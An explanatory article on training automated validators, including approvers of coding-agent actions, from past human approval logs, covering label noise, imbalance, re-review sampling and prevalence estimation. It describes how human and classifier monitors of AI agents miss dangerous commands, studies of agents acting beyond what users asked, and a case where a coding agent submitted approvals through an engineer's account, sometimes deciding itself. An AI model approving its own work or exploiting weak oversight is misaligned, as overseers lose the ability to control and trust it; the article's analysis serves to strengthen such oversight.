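# Training an automated validator on past human approvals: how careless review is learned, how to detect it and how to correct it

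## How past approvals become training labels

An automated validator is a program that examines a submitted item and approves or rejects it. The item may be a software change, an AI agent's proposed action, a security alert or a document. Some validators apply fixed rules, and some are general language models with written instructions. Others are classifiers, which learn to sort items into categories from examples that people have already labelled. An organisation with years of human review decisions on file can use them as training examples, and a validator that learns from them will tend to approve the kinds of items its reviewers approved. Whether those approvals are sound depends on how the reviewers made their decisions.

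A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, usually asks its user before certain steps. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, asked before 15.8% of the agent's actions in one week of command-line sessions, and that users approved 97.1% of the requests. Kiro can now pass these requests to an Anthropic language model, which approves them, blocks them or refers them to the user. Other systems learn from users' own answers. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent with a small classifier that updates after every decision the developer makes. The classifier weighs 13 features of a proposed action, including the size of the change and the number of earlier approvals and denials. Five approvals on a utility file make the agent less likely to ask about that file again.

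In code review, colleagues read a proposed change before it becomes part of the shared program. In *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) found 24 studies from 2015 to 2024 that automate some part of this work. Several of them do so by predicting whether reviewers will accept a change without comment. Security teams do similar work when they sort alerts, most of which are harmless, and some teams now let a model trained on their analysts' decisions close the harmless ones.

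The main reason to train on past decisions is cost, because experts are expensive and their labels go out of date. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), who tune language-model judges of code at Meta, point out that hand-made labels go stale whenever the agent, the model or the mix of code changes, and that in practice many teams never validate their judges at all. Ordinary development work already produces outcomes, since tests pass or fail and changes are either merged into the main code or abandoned. The supply is also very large. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) drew about 266,000 training examples for a single task from the review history of open-source projects, without having a panel of experts judge each one.

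Past decisions also contain local knowledge that a general model lacks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant might share, then trained a model to predict their further choices. Without any history of a person's decisions, the model matched the person's choice 66.9% of the time, and a history of only one to four queries improved that by 10.8%. Wu and colleagues also observed that participants often granted too much or too little access, so a model that matched every choice would have reproduced those mistakes.

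### From a decision to a label

Suppose a developer submits a change to the code that retries failed card payments. The change works, but it removes a check, so the shop will occasionally charge a customer twice. The missing check is a *fault*, meaning a defect that warrants rejecting the item whether or not a reviewer notices it.

The change reaches a colleague late in the afternoon, along with eleven others. She opens it, sees tidy code and passing tests, and clicks "approve" within half a minute. This is a *perfunctory approval*, one with too little scrutiny behind it to reveal a fault. The review tool logs the item's number, her name, the time and the word "approved", but not what she read or checked. The log would show the same decision if she had spent an hour on the change and tested every path through it.

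A year later an engineer builds a training set from the log. He joins each entry to the text of the change and converts the decisions to numbers, 1 for rejected and 0 for approved. Each row is now a training example, an input paired with the answer the classifier should give. The 0 in the payment row is an *approval label*. Although the reviewer did approve the change, the training procedure treats the 0 as "no fault", which is false. She did not object to the change, but she never established that it was sound.

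Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores are close to the labels, so the payment row lowers the scores of similar changes. Some weeks later, another developer removes a similar check. The validator scores this change below its *rejection threshold*, the score above which it rejects, and approves it without anyone reading the change.

Published systems make the same conversion, usually in a sentence or two of the data section. Li and colleagues treat every change that drew a comment as suspicious, while changes without comments "are labeled as correct". A change that drew no comment because nobody read it is therefore labeled correct too. Security data can work the same way. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes an alert-sorting system in which any alert that analysts leave out of an investigation immediately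 counts as benign. Shukla and colleagues write that Hedwig may stop asking once it has evidence that similar actions were "safe and acceptable". Much of that evidence is a count of approvals, though Hedwig also tracks failed checks and how carefully the developer reviews.

Predicting approvals is a legitimate task. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) is about whether a project will merge a pull request (a change submitted for review) or close it, and treats acceptance as the project's decision. Forecasting a review queue requires exactly that label. Predicting approvals becomes a problem when the forecast that reviewers would have approved a change replaces the review.

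Rejections need the same care as approvals. Shahidi and colleagues found that many of the abandoned changes in their data were drafts the team discarded before any code reviewer saw them. They also looked at 57 changes that were abandoned after review and had comments giving a reason. In only 27 of these did the comments point to a problem visible in the code. The others were duplicates, had been replaced by newer work, or had been closed by a clean-up program for being old.

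### The example log

An invented log of 10,000 items makes it possible to quantify all this. Unlike real logs, it records which items were actually faulty.

| | Reviewers rejected | Reviewers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 68 | 432 | 500 |
| Sound items | 19 | 9,481 | 9,500 |
| Total | 87 | 9,913 | 10,000 |

*Fault prevalence* is the share of all items that are faulty, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that a reviewer or validator rejects. These reviewers rejected 68 of 500, or 13.6%. The programmer Simon Willison reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the same share refused a planted dangerous command. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that a reviewer or validator rejects. These reviewers rejected 19 of 9,500, or 0.2%.

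An organisation that keeps such a log sees only the bottom row, 87 rejections and 9,913 approvals. Flawless reviewers would have produced the same totals if only 87 of the 10,000 items had been faulty, so the organisation cannot tell from the totals whether careful reviewers saw few faulty items or careless reviewers missed many. An approval in this log also adds little information, because it raises the chance that an item is sound only from 95% to 95.6%.

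*Agreement* is the share of items on which the validator makes the same decision as the past reviewer. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out learning-theory notation that helps show how agreement relates to correctness. For an item x, h(x) is the classifier's answer, c(x) is the true answer and y is the recorded label. The classifier's *risk* is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x), and its *disagreement rate* is the probability that h(x) ≠ y. Agreement is one minus the disagreement rate. If every label is correct, the risk and the disagreement rate are equal. In the example log, 451 labels are wrong (432 missed faults and 19 false alarms), so a validator that reproduced every past decision would have a disagreement rate of zero but would still be wrong on 4.5% of the items.

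Papers usually report "recall" or "sensitivity" rather than "catch rate". Both terms mean the share of the positive class that the classifier identifies, and researchers choose which class is positive. Li and colleagues choose the changes with issues, so their recall of 65.6% is a catch rate, to the extent that a comment indicates a fault. Shahidi and colleagues use recall on landed changes as their target, which is the share of good work that the judge passes, or one minus the false alarm rate. On 43 changes outside the training data, their retuned judge met its recall target of 0.90 by passing 18 of the 20 that had landed, but it failed only 12 of the 23 abandoned ones. The reviewers in the example log have a recall of 13.6% if faulty is the positive class and 99.8% if sound is. In the second case, the catch rate is called the "true negative rate" and a "false positive" is a faulty item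 that was approved, whereas in the first case a false positive is a sound item that was held up unnecessarily. It helps to check which class is positive before comparing papers on this subject.

### Imbalance and noise

Approvals outnumber rejections in the example log by about 114 to 1. When one label far outnumbers the other in a training set, it is called *class imbalance*, and real review data can be nearly as lopsided. One data set in the survey by Heumüller and Ortmeier has 769 rejections among 35,640 fragments of changed code, and in another, reviewers commented on only a tenth of the fragments. The imbalance varies widely between projects, however. Across nine projects in a third data set, the share of the negative class ranged from 6% to 91%.

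*Label noise* means labels that differ from the truth. Diochnos lists human error, ambiguity and faulty annotation pipelines among its causes. The noise is uniform if reviewers are equally likely to miss every fault, and item-dependent if they miss some kinds more often than others. Nearly all the wrong labels in the example log, 432 of 451, are approvals of faulty items.

Many such approvals happen because nobody really looked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Under one of the study's three permission schemes, 148 of these unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them. A log would show 133 ordinary approvals. Careful reviewers can also approve faulty work, because some faults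 are not visible in what they are shown. Shahidi and colleagues gave engineers 36 code changes that had failed hidden tests, mixed with 20 that had passed, and the engineers spent about five minutes on each. One team did not mark 33 of the 36 as incorrect, and a second team missed 32. These reviews took far longer than half-minute approvals but would have produced much the same labels.

Imbalance and noise tend to occur together and are easily confused. If reviewers had made no mistakes on the same 10,000 items, they would have rejected all 500 faulty ones and approved the other 9,500. Every label would be correct, but approvals would still outnumber rejections by 19 to 1 because most items are sound. The missed faults raise that ratio to 114 to 1, so this kind of noise makes an existing imbalance worse.

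Noise without imbalance is just as easy to produce. Li and colleagues had two to three times as many changes without comments as with them, and evened the numbers by discarding uncommented changes at random. Random discarding doesn't change the share of wrong labels among those that remain. Applied to the example log, it would keep 87 of the 9,913 approvals to match the 87 rejections, and about four of those 87 approvals would be faulty items labelled sound, the same 4.4% as before. Correcting all 451 wrong labels would remove the noise but leave the imbalance, with 19 sound items for every faulty one.

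## Checking how much scrutiny the approvals received

A review log usually has enough detail for an engineer to break the approvals down by reviewer and type of item, look at how long each decision took, read the comments, and see how far into a working session each decision came. These checks take little work because nobody has to reopen an item, but their results are ambiguous. A *re-review*, a second, careful and independent examination of items already decided, takes much more work and provides an estimate of the catch rate.

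### Approval rates by reviewer and item type

The first thing to check is whether the reviewers were people. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is technical lead and agents write much of the code. Over two weeks in October 2026, 263 changes entered the main code, not counting routine updates by a bot, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, a coding agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes it had made the decision itself. Nobody recorded which, so in a training set drawn from these records, all 71 would look like ordinary approvals by a senior engineer.

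Standing permissions cause a similar problem with agents' actions. Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with a setting that lets the agent run any tool without asking. If a log marks the actions in such sessions as approved, the engineer should remove them from the training data, since nobody decided on them.

Even after this cleaning, approval rates can be very high. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, almost exactly the 97.1% that Giri and Raina found for Kiro. Anthropic thinks many users approve requests by reflex, and points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But careful users would also reject plans more often than commands, because most single commands are harmless, while someone may want to change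 a plan for many reasons.

The difficulty is that rejections come from two sources, faulty items that reviewers caught and sound items that they rejected by mistake:

rejection rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

For the example log, this gives 0.05 × 0.136 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0087, or 87 rejections in 10,000. The log gives only the overall rejection rate, and the formula for that rate has three unknowns. A rejection rate of 3% fits all of the following cases.

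| Fault prevalence | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 22% | 13.6% | 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 22% | 2% | 3% |
| any | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Every rejection in the first two rows is correct, but one team catches every fault while the other, which has many more to find, misses most of them. The reviewers in the last row reject items at random. A high approval rate can also occur without reviewer fatigue. Giri and Raina report that during a week of internal use at Amazon, the language model that now reviews actions for Kiro let roughly 97% of them through without asking the user.

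Comparing reviewers is more useful, if they saw similar items. When a team assigns items of one type at random, fault prevalence is about the same for everyone, so a reviewer who approves 99.5% where colleagues approve 96% must differ from them in catch rate, false alarm rate or both. When reviewers choose their own items, the difference may only reflect that one of them picks easier items.

A change in a reviewer's approval rate as they gain experience seems to be even better evidence of how much scrutiny they give. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents, covering 11,429 reviews. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the share ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The size of the pull requests barely changed,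 and approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the code. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All four of the main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They suggest rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals by one reviewer, which is sensible whatever caused the trend.

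### Time per decision

Review tools commonly log when an item arrived and when someone decided on it, but the item spends much of that interval waiting for a reviewer. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median interval grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues had lengthened, while reviewers commented less. The gap between one reviewer's consecutive decisions is a better measure of time spent reviewing. Someone who approves twelve changes in six minutes has spent an average of half a minute on each, unless she read them beforehand.

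Actual reading time is only a loose measure of scrutiny too. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as written by a language model. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by as much as 60% in a complex one. Their eyes still moved in jumps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read those passages no more closely, though many participants believed that they had. The study did not measure how many of the planted faults participants found, so the extra time may have helped in a way that eye tracking could not detect.

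Some very quick approvals are legitimate. At Bashi AI, later commits cancelled earlier approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests, so reviewers had to approve them again. One engineer told Manji that approving again was "close to zero effort" when the change itself was the same. An audit should therefore time the first approval of each version. Timing is mainly useful for finding approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the item, such as approval of 900 changed lines after half a minute. Longer times don't prove careful review, since a reviewer can spend ten minutes on 20 lines without looking for the missing check.

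### Comments left

Approvals without comments are an obvious place to look for inattention. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, studied pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had comment-free reviews. In their manual analysis, superficial reviews, known as LGTM ("looks good to me") reviews, were 3.5 times as frequent among the comment-free reviews as among the others.

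The 64.7% is therefore not the share of changes that reviewers approved without checking them carefully. A ratio of 3.5 would hold if 70% of the silent reviews and 20% of the others were superficial, but also if the shares were 7% and 2%. Gön and colleagues also found more commits added after approval when the review had no comments, so the version that a reviewer approved may differ from the one in the training set. But they found no significant difference in how often developers reopened the associated issues. One might expect more reopened issues if silence usually meant inattention, but the reopening rate is a crude measure because a missed fault can surface much later under a new issue.

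Careful reviewers also have good reasons to approve without commenting. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), which observed reviewers at work, found that some came to understand the whole change, some focused on one aspect or read only a section, and others read superficially and relied on tests or other reviewers. Any of these reviews can end in approval without a comment. Flawless reviewers of the example log would have approved 9,500 sound items, and they might have had no comments on any of them.

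Silent approval also differs from no review at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, of which 61.38% had no recorded review activity and only 15.9% had visible human participation. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests and 30.5% of its human-written ones without human review. An engineer who assumes that somebody approved every merged change would label all of these as approved.

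A comment does not prove scrutiny either, even if it is long. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) classifies 4,789 comments on changes to the instruction files that guide coding agents. Of the human comments, 18.9% were bare sign-offs, and 39.5% of the comments by AI reviewers summarised the change without judging it. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Review agents there draft the reviews and the engineer checks their findings, but as Manji notes, the records cannot show how closely.

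Comments are still worth reading because they sometimes contradict the label. The same engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", which was to fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A training set would therefore label both changes as sound, even though the reviewer had noticed the problem.

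### Position in the session

Reviewers may also become less careful as a session goes on. Anthropic tested this in the study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

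Only 143 refused, the same 13.6% as in the example log. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated classifier it offers in place of the prompts, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Its block rate did not change with session length. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed, leaving 110 dangerous commands that both allowed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, accepts that constant confirmation wears people out but stresses the 11% that the classifier missed.

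Because the commands were planted, the 13.6% is a directly measured catch rate, which an ordinary log can't provide. It applies to clearly dangerous commands, and people would presumably catch fewer subtle ones. The testers may have been careless because they had no projects of their own at risk, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and its article gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

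For the same reason, dividing the 3% of prompts that real users refuse by the 13.6% does not show that 22% of real commands are dangerous. Users also refuse harmless commands that they do not want.

In an ordinary log, the corresponding check is to plot the rejection rate against the number of decisions the reviewer had already made that day. If items arrive in random order, bad items are equally common early and late, so a falling rejection rate means that the catch rate or the false alarm rate is falling. An agent's actions do not arrive in random order, since a task may begin with reading files and end with changing them, so the comparison has to be made within one type of action. Vigilance may also not decline in some settings. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites recent research suggesting that the loss of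 vigilance seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read mammograms.

### Why people miss rare faults

People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare, even if they aren't tired. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. They study it in visual search experiments, where participants look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Kunar and colleagues describe an early experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

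Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence of targets (1% to 30%, but mostly 2% to 5%) with a prevalence of about half. The analysis separates *discrimination*, the ability to tell displays with a target from those without, from the *criterion*, how much evidence a person needs before answering "present". (Caruso and colleagues call discrimination "sensitivity", which elsewhere means the catch rate.) At low prevalence, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discrimination did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average, though probably not enough to explain a shift this large.

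The usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the reviewers in the example log, d′ is −1.10 − (−2.88) = 1.78. People with the same d′ but no leaning towards either answer would catch about 81% of the faults and reject about 19% of the sound items. The reviewers' catch rate of 13.6% may therefore come from people who can recognise faults but want a lot of evidence before they reject anything. However, the calculation assumes that they looked at the items, because somebody who approves a change without opening it has no evidence to weigh.

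Feedback after every decision increased the shift by about 0.97 standard deviations. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, and Caruso and colleagues think this strengthens the expectation that nothing is there. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six comparisons came from one publication. The content of the feedback also matters. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some untrained participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without.

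People sometimes do the opposite and widen a category as it becomes rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which participants sorted items one at a time, without feedback. As members of one category became rarer, participants began to include borderline cases they had previously excluded. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and experts to identify cancerous blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report cancerous cells when these were rare. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

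Most reviewing resembles the experiments without feedback, because reviewers rarely learn immediately whether an approval was right, and a missed fault may take weeks to surface. This suggests a smaller shift than 1.80, and perhaps that reviewers grow fussier about minor matters as serious faults become scarce. But a reviewer who approves something and hears nothing more may take that as confirmation. Rejecting an item also means writing an explanation and perhaps having an argument, whereas in the laboratory either answer took one key press. The experiments are a good reason to expect missed faults wherever faults are rare, even among experts, but one cannot work out a particular team's catch rate from them.

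### Re-reviewing a random sample of approvals

To estimate that catch rate, the engineer needs to know how many of the approved items were faulty. In the example log, the engineer could draw 500 of the 9,913 approvals at random, add all 87 rejections, shuffle the items and hide the original decisions. Careful reviewers would then examine every item, with enough time to run the code. Suppose they find 22 faulty items among the 500 approvals and confirm 68 of the 87 rejections.

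The first reviewers then missed about 22/500 × 9,913 ≈ 436 faults. Adding the 68 they caught makes 504, a prevalence of 5.0%. Their catch rate is 68/504, or 13.5%, and their false alarm rate is 19/9,496, or 0.2%. All three estimates are close to the true values. Including the rejections also raises the share of faulty items in the pile from about 4% to 15%, which should make the re-reviewers less prone to the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues mention that having two people search the same display also reduces the effect.

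The sample has to be fairly large. With 22 faults in 500 approvals, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty approvals is about 2.9% to 6.6%, which puts the catch rate between 9% and 19%. With four faults in 100, the catch rate could be between 7% and 30%. Even if a sample of 500 contained no faults, the whole log could still contain about 59 missed faults, which would make the catch rate only 53%.

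The sample also has to be random. Re-reviewing only the fast or silent approvals will probably turn up more faults per hour, but the team will learn little about the rest. A team that wants separate figures for each reviewer or item type can sample at random within each group, then weight the results by group size to get an overall figure.

Once a team knows its catch rate and false alarm rate, it can rearrange the equation to estimate prevalence in later months from the rejection rate alone:

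prevalence = (rejection rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives a short derivation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' work, and estimates both error rates from items labelled by people. Past approvals would not be suitable as these labels because their accuracy is in doubt.

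When faults are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the formula's result a lot. With the example log's true rates, it gives (0.0087 − 0.002)/(0.136 − 0.002) = 5%, but if the team believed the false alarm rate to be 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the result would fall to 2.8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false alarms dominate the error when violations are rare. It also warns that average error rates mislead if they come from a different mix of items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the catch rate barely exceeds the false alarm rate.

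The formula cannot correct the rejection rate of a reviewer who never rejects anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations with customer-facing agents. If such a judge flagged 10% of items, the true share of defects would be between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it raised false alarms. If it flagged none, the true share could be almost anything, and only independent human labels could narrow the range.

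Re-reviewers make mistakes too, and these tend to make the original reviewers' estimated catch rate too high. The 68 faults that the first reviewers caught are probably the more obvious ones. If the re-reviewers recognise all of those but only half of the faults that the first reviewers missed, they would find 11 faulty approvals in the sample instead of 22, and the estimated catch rate would rise from 13.5% to 24%. False alarms lower the estimate. If the re-reviewers wrongly condemned 1% of the sound items, they would add about five faults to the 22, so a finding should count only if they can demonstrate the fault. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers estimation when no test is perfect.

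Giving reviewers more time does not always help them find faults, as the hidden-test experiment by Shahidi and colleagues showed. Re-reviewers should therefore have test results and later incident reports along with the item itself. To estimate how many faults they still miss, a team can plant known faults and count how many are caught. *Towards better code reviews* (Mukhtarov, Abdul and colleagues, 2023) reports a small trial of this method with eight developers.

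## What a classifier learns from approval-dominated labels

A team can estimate how often its reviewers catch a fault by re-reviewing a sample of its approvals. This rate largely determines what a classifier can learn from the reviewers' decisions.

### The score a classifier learns

Let η(x) be the probability that an item x is faulty, given everything the classifier receives about it. η(x) may be close to 1 for a change that removes the check against double charging, and it is close to 0 for a corrected spelling mistake. Let c be the reviewers' catch rate and f their false alarm rate, and assume for now that both are the same for every item.

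The formula for the overall rejection rate also works for a single item, with η(x) in place of fault prevalence:

P(rejected | x) = c·η(x) + f·(1 − η(x)) = f + (c − f)·η(x)

Training estimates the probability that reviewers reject an item, because the review log records their decisions and not the item's faults. Many classifiers train on *log loss*, which penalizes a score p by −log p if the label is "rejected" and by −log(1 − p) if it is "approved". Suppose reviewers reject a share q of the items that look just like an item x. The average penalty on those items is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the score equals the share of those items that reviewers rejected, regardless of how many were faulty.

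With the rates from the example log, the learned score is 0.002 + 0.134·η(x). An item with an even chance of being faulty scores 0.069, and one that is certainly faulty scores 0.136, the maximum. At the usual rejection threshold of 0.5, this validator therefore approves everything. Its catch rate is zero, lower than that of the reviewers it learned from.

Suppose 100 past changes all removed the same payment check, and reviewers approved about 86 of them and rejected about 14. With a threshold of one half, the classifier in effect takes a majority vote of those decisions, so it would approve another change that removed the check.

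More generally, the validator rejects an item at this threshold only if η(x) > (1/2 − f)/(c − f). If f < c < 1/2, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the validator rejects nothing. The table shows the effect of other catch rates, with the false alarm rate still at 0.2%.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Highest possible score | Validator rejects if the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
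| 13.6% | 0.136 | (never rejects) |
| 40% | 0.40 | (never rejects) |
| 60% | 0.60 | 83% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 62% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

If reviewers catch more than half of the faults, most faulty items are labelled as rejected, and a classifier that learns the majority label can outperform the reviewers. For example, if they catch 80% of faults and the classifier can recognise every fault from the item, it will reject all the faulty items. It will reject none if reviewers catch only 40%, because most faulty items will have been labelled as approved.

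The formula does not include fault prevalence, so the result is the same whether 5% or 50% of items are faulty. Weighting rejections more heavily in training would raise the scores, but this has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

The formula describes a well-fitted model with plenty of data, and real classifiers deviate from it. A flexible model may memorise some of the 87 rejected items and give high scores to anything that resembles them. A model that is too simple can also give scores that are too high. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, point out that a linear logistic regression can give extreme inputs scores close to 1, however noisy the labels were. A few rejections at a threshold of one half are therefore consistent with the analysis above.

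### What imbalance adds

Imbalance is a separate problem. In principle, imbalance alone does no harm, but in practice it makes faults harder to learn. With flawless reviewers, c would be 1 and f would be 0, so the learned score would be η(x). At a threshold of one half, the validator would then reject every fault it could recognise, despite the remaining imbalance of 19 to 1.

One reason is that approving everything gives a very low loss. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) note in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that a classifier can have almost no error by always predicting the majority class, without learning anything from the data. On the example log, approving everything contradicts only 87 of the 10,000 labels. A perfect validator would contradict 451, so its measured error would be about five times as high.

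The problem is less severe with log loss, but most of the improvement still comes from learning that approvals are common. A classifier that initially scores every item at 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. Scoring every item at 0.0087, the overall rejection rate, reduces the loss to 0.050. If the classifier then learned to distinguish every faulty item from every sound one, the loss would fall only to 0.034. The classifier can therefore achieve about 97.5% of the possible improvement without learning anything about faults. An engineer who sees the loss drop steeply and level off could easily conclude that training has finished.

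Rejections also have little influence on training. At the start, each approval lowers the scores as strongly as each rejection raises them, and there are 114 times as many approvals. Training usually uses small batches, and with 64 random items per batch, 57% of batches will contain no rejections.

The remaining rejections must also cover every kind of fault. If one kind occurred five times in the example log, there is a 48% chance that the reviewers missed all five, leaving the classifier with no rejected example of it. Also, 19 of the 87 rejections, more than a fifth, are sound items.

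Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, show how much can depend on these few examples. In their model, items are points from a normal distribution in d dimensions, and a flat boundary cuts off the rare class, a share p of the items. Without label noise, averaging only the rare examples gives the direction of the boundary from roughly d/p reviewed items. Averaging all examples takes roughly d/p², or 20 times as many when p is 5%. The advantage disappears if every label has the same chance of being wrong, because mislabelled common items then swamp the rare ones. Mazumdar and colleagues compare such errors to those of annotators who answer without looking.

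Perfunctory approval is less damaging in one respect, because it removes faulty items from the rejections without adding sound ones. But when faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can leave more sound items than faulty ones among the rejections. If the reviewers had rejected 2% of sound items instead of 0.2%, the log would contain 190 rejected sound items and 68 rejected faulty ones.

A longer log helps with imbalance but not with missed faults. Ten times as many items would provide about 680 caught faults to learn from, but the classifier would still give an item that is certainly faulty a score of 13.6%.

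### When the ranking survives

The learned score, f + (c − f)·η(x), increases with η(x) as long as c is greater than f. The payment change scores 0.136 and the spelling correction 0.002. At a threshold of one half, the validator approves both, but it ranks them correctly. Menon and colleagues prove that this ordering is preserved under a more general kind of label error and derive the consequences for two common performance measures.

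*Balanced error* is the average of the share of faulty items that the validator approves and the share of sound items that it rejects. A validator that approves everything has a balanced error of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random faulty item scores higher than a random sound one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

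Let α be the share of sound items among the rejections and β the share of faulty items among the approvals. Menon and colleagues show that, for any classifier,

balanced error on reviewers' labels = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β)/2

The same equation holds for the AUC. If α + β is less than 1 (equivalently, if c is greater than f), a classifier that does better on the reviewers' labels also does better on the true ones. An engineer can therefore optimise either measure using the reviewers' labels, without knowing α or β.

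In the example log, α is 19/87, or 0.218, and β is 432/9,913, or 0.044. Measured on the reviewers' labels, constant approval has a balanced error of 50% and a perfect validator has one of 13.1%. Balanced error therefore correctly ranks the perfect validator first, whereas plain error ranked constant approval first. The measured values are still wrong, since a perfect validator would have a measured AUC of only 0.87, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 would measure 0.80.

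Menon and colleagues also tested this by randomly flipping labels in the training portions of public data sets. They trained a small neural network on the flipped labels, evaluated it against correct ones, and repeated each test 100 times. On a spam data set, flipping 10% of the positive labels raised the balanced error from 6.9% to 7.1% and lowered the AUC from 0.975 to 0.973. Flipping 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones gave a balanced error of 10.5% and an AUC of 0.951. These losses are small, but the highest flip rate they tried was 49%, well below the 86.4% of faults that reviewers missed in the example log.

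Plain error also ranks classifiers correctly in the special case where every label has the same probability of being flipped, and that probability is below one half. Diochnos explains that a classifier with fewer real errors can then be expected to contradict fewer labels. Approval records don't meet this condition, because the chance of a wrong label is 86.4% for a faulty item and 0.2% for a sound one.

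The theorem about balanced error and AUC mainly requires that reviewers have the same chance of missing each fault and the same chance of rejecting each sound item. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the rejection probabilities, and there must be enough data to estimate them. Menon and colleagues bound how far a classifier's balanced error can be from the best possible, given how well it has learned the reviewers' labels. The bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − α − β) for noise and another of 1/(2r(1 − r)) for imbalance, where r is the rejection rate. These factors are 1 and 2 for correct, evenly split labels and about 1.4 and 58 for the example log, so by this measure the shortage of rejections weakens the guarantee far more than the wrong labels do.

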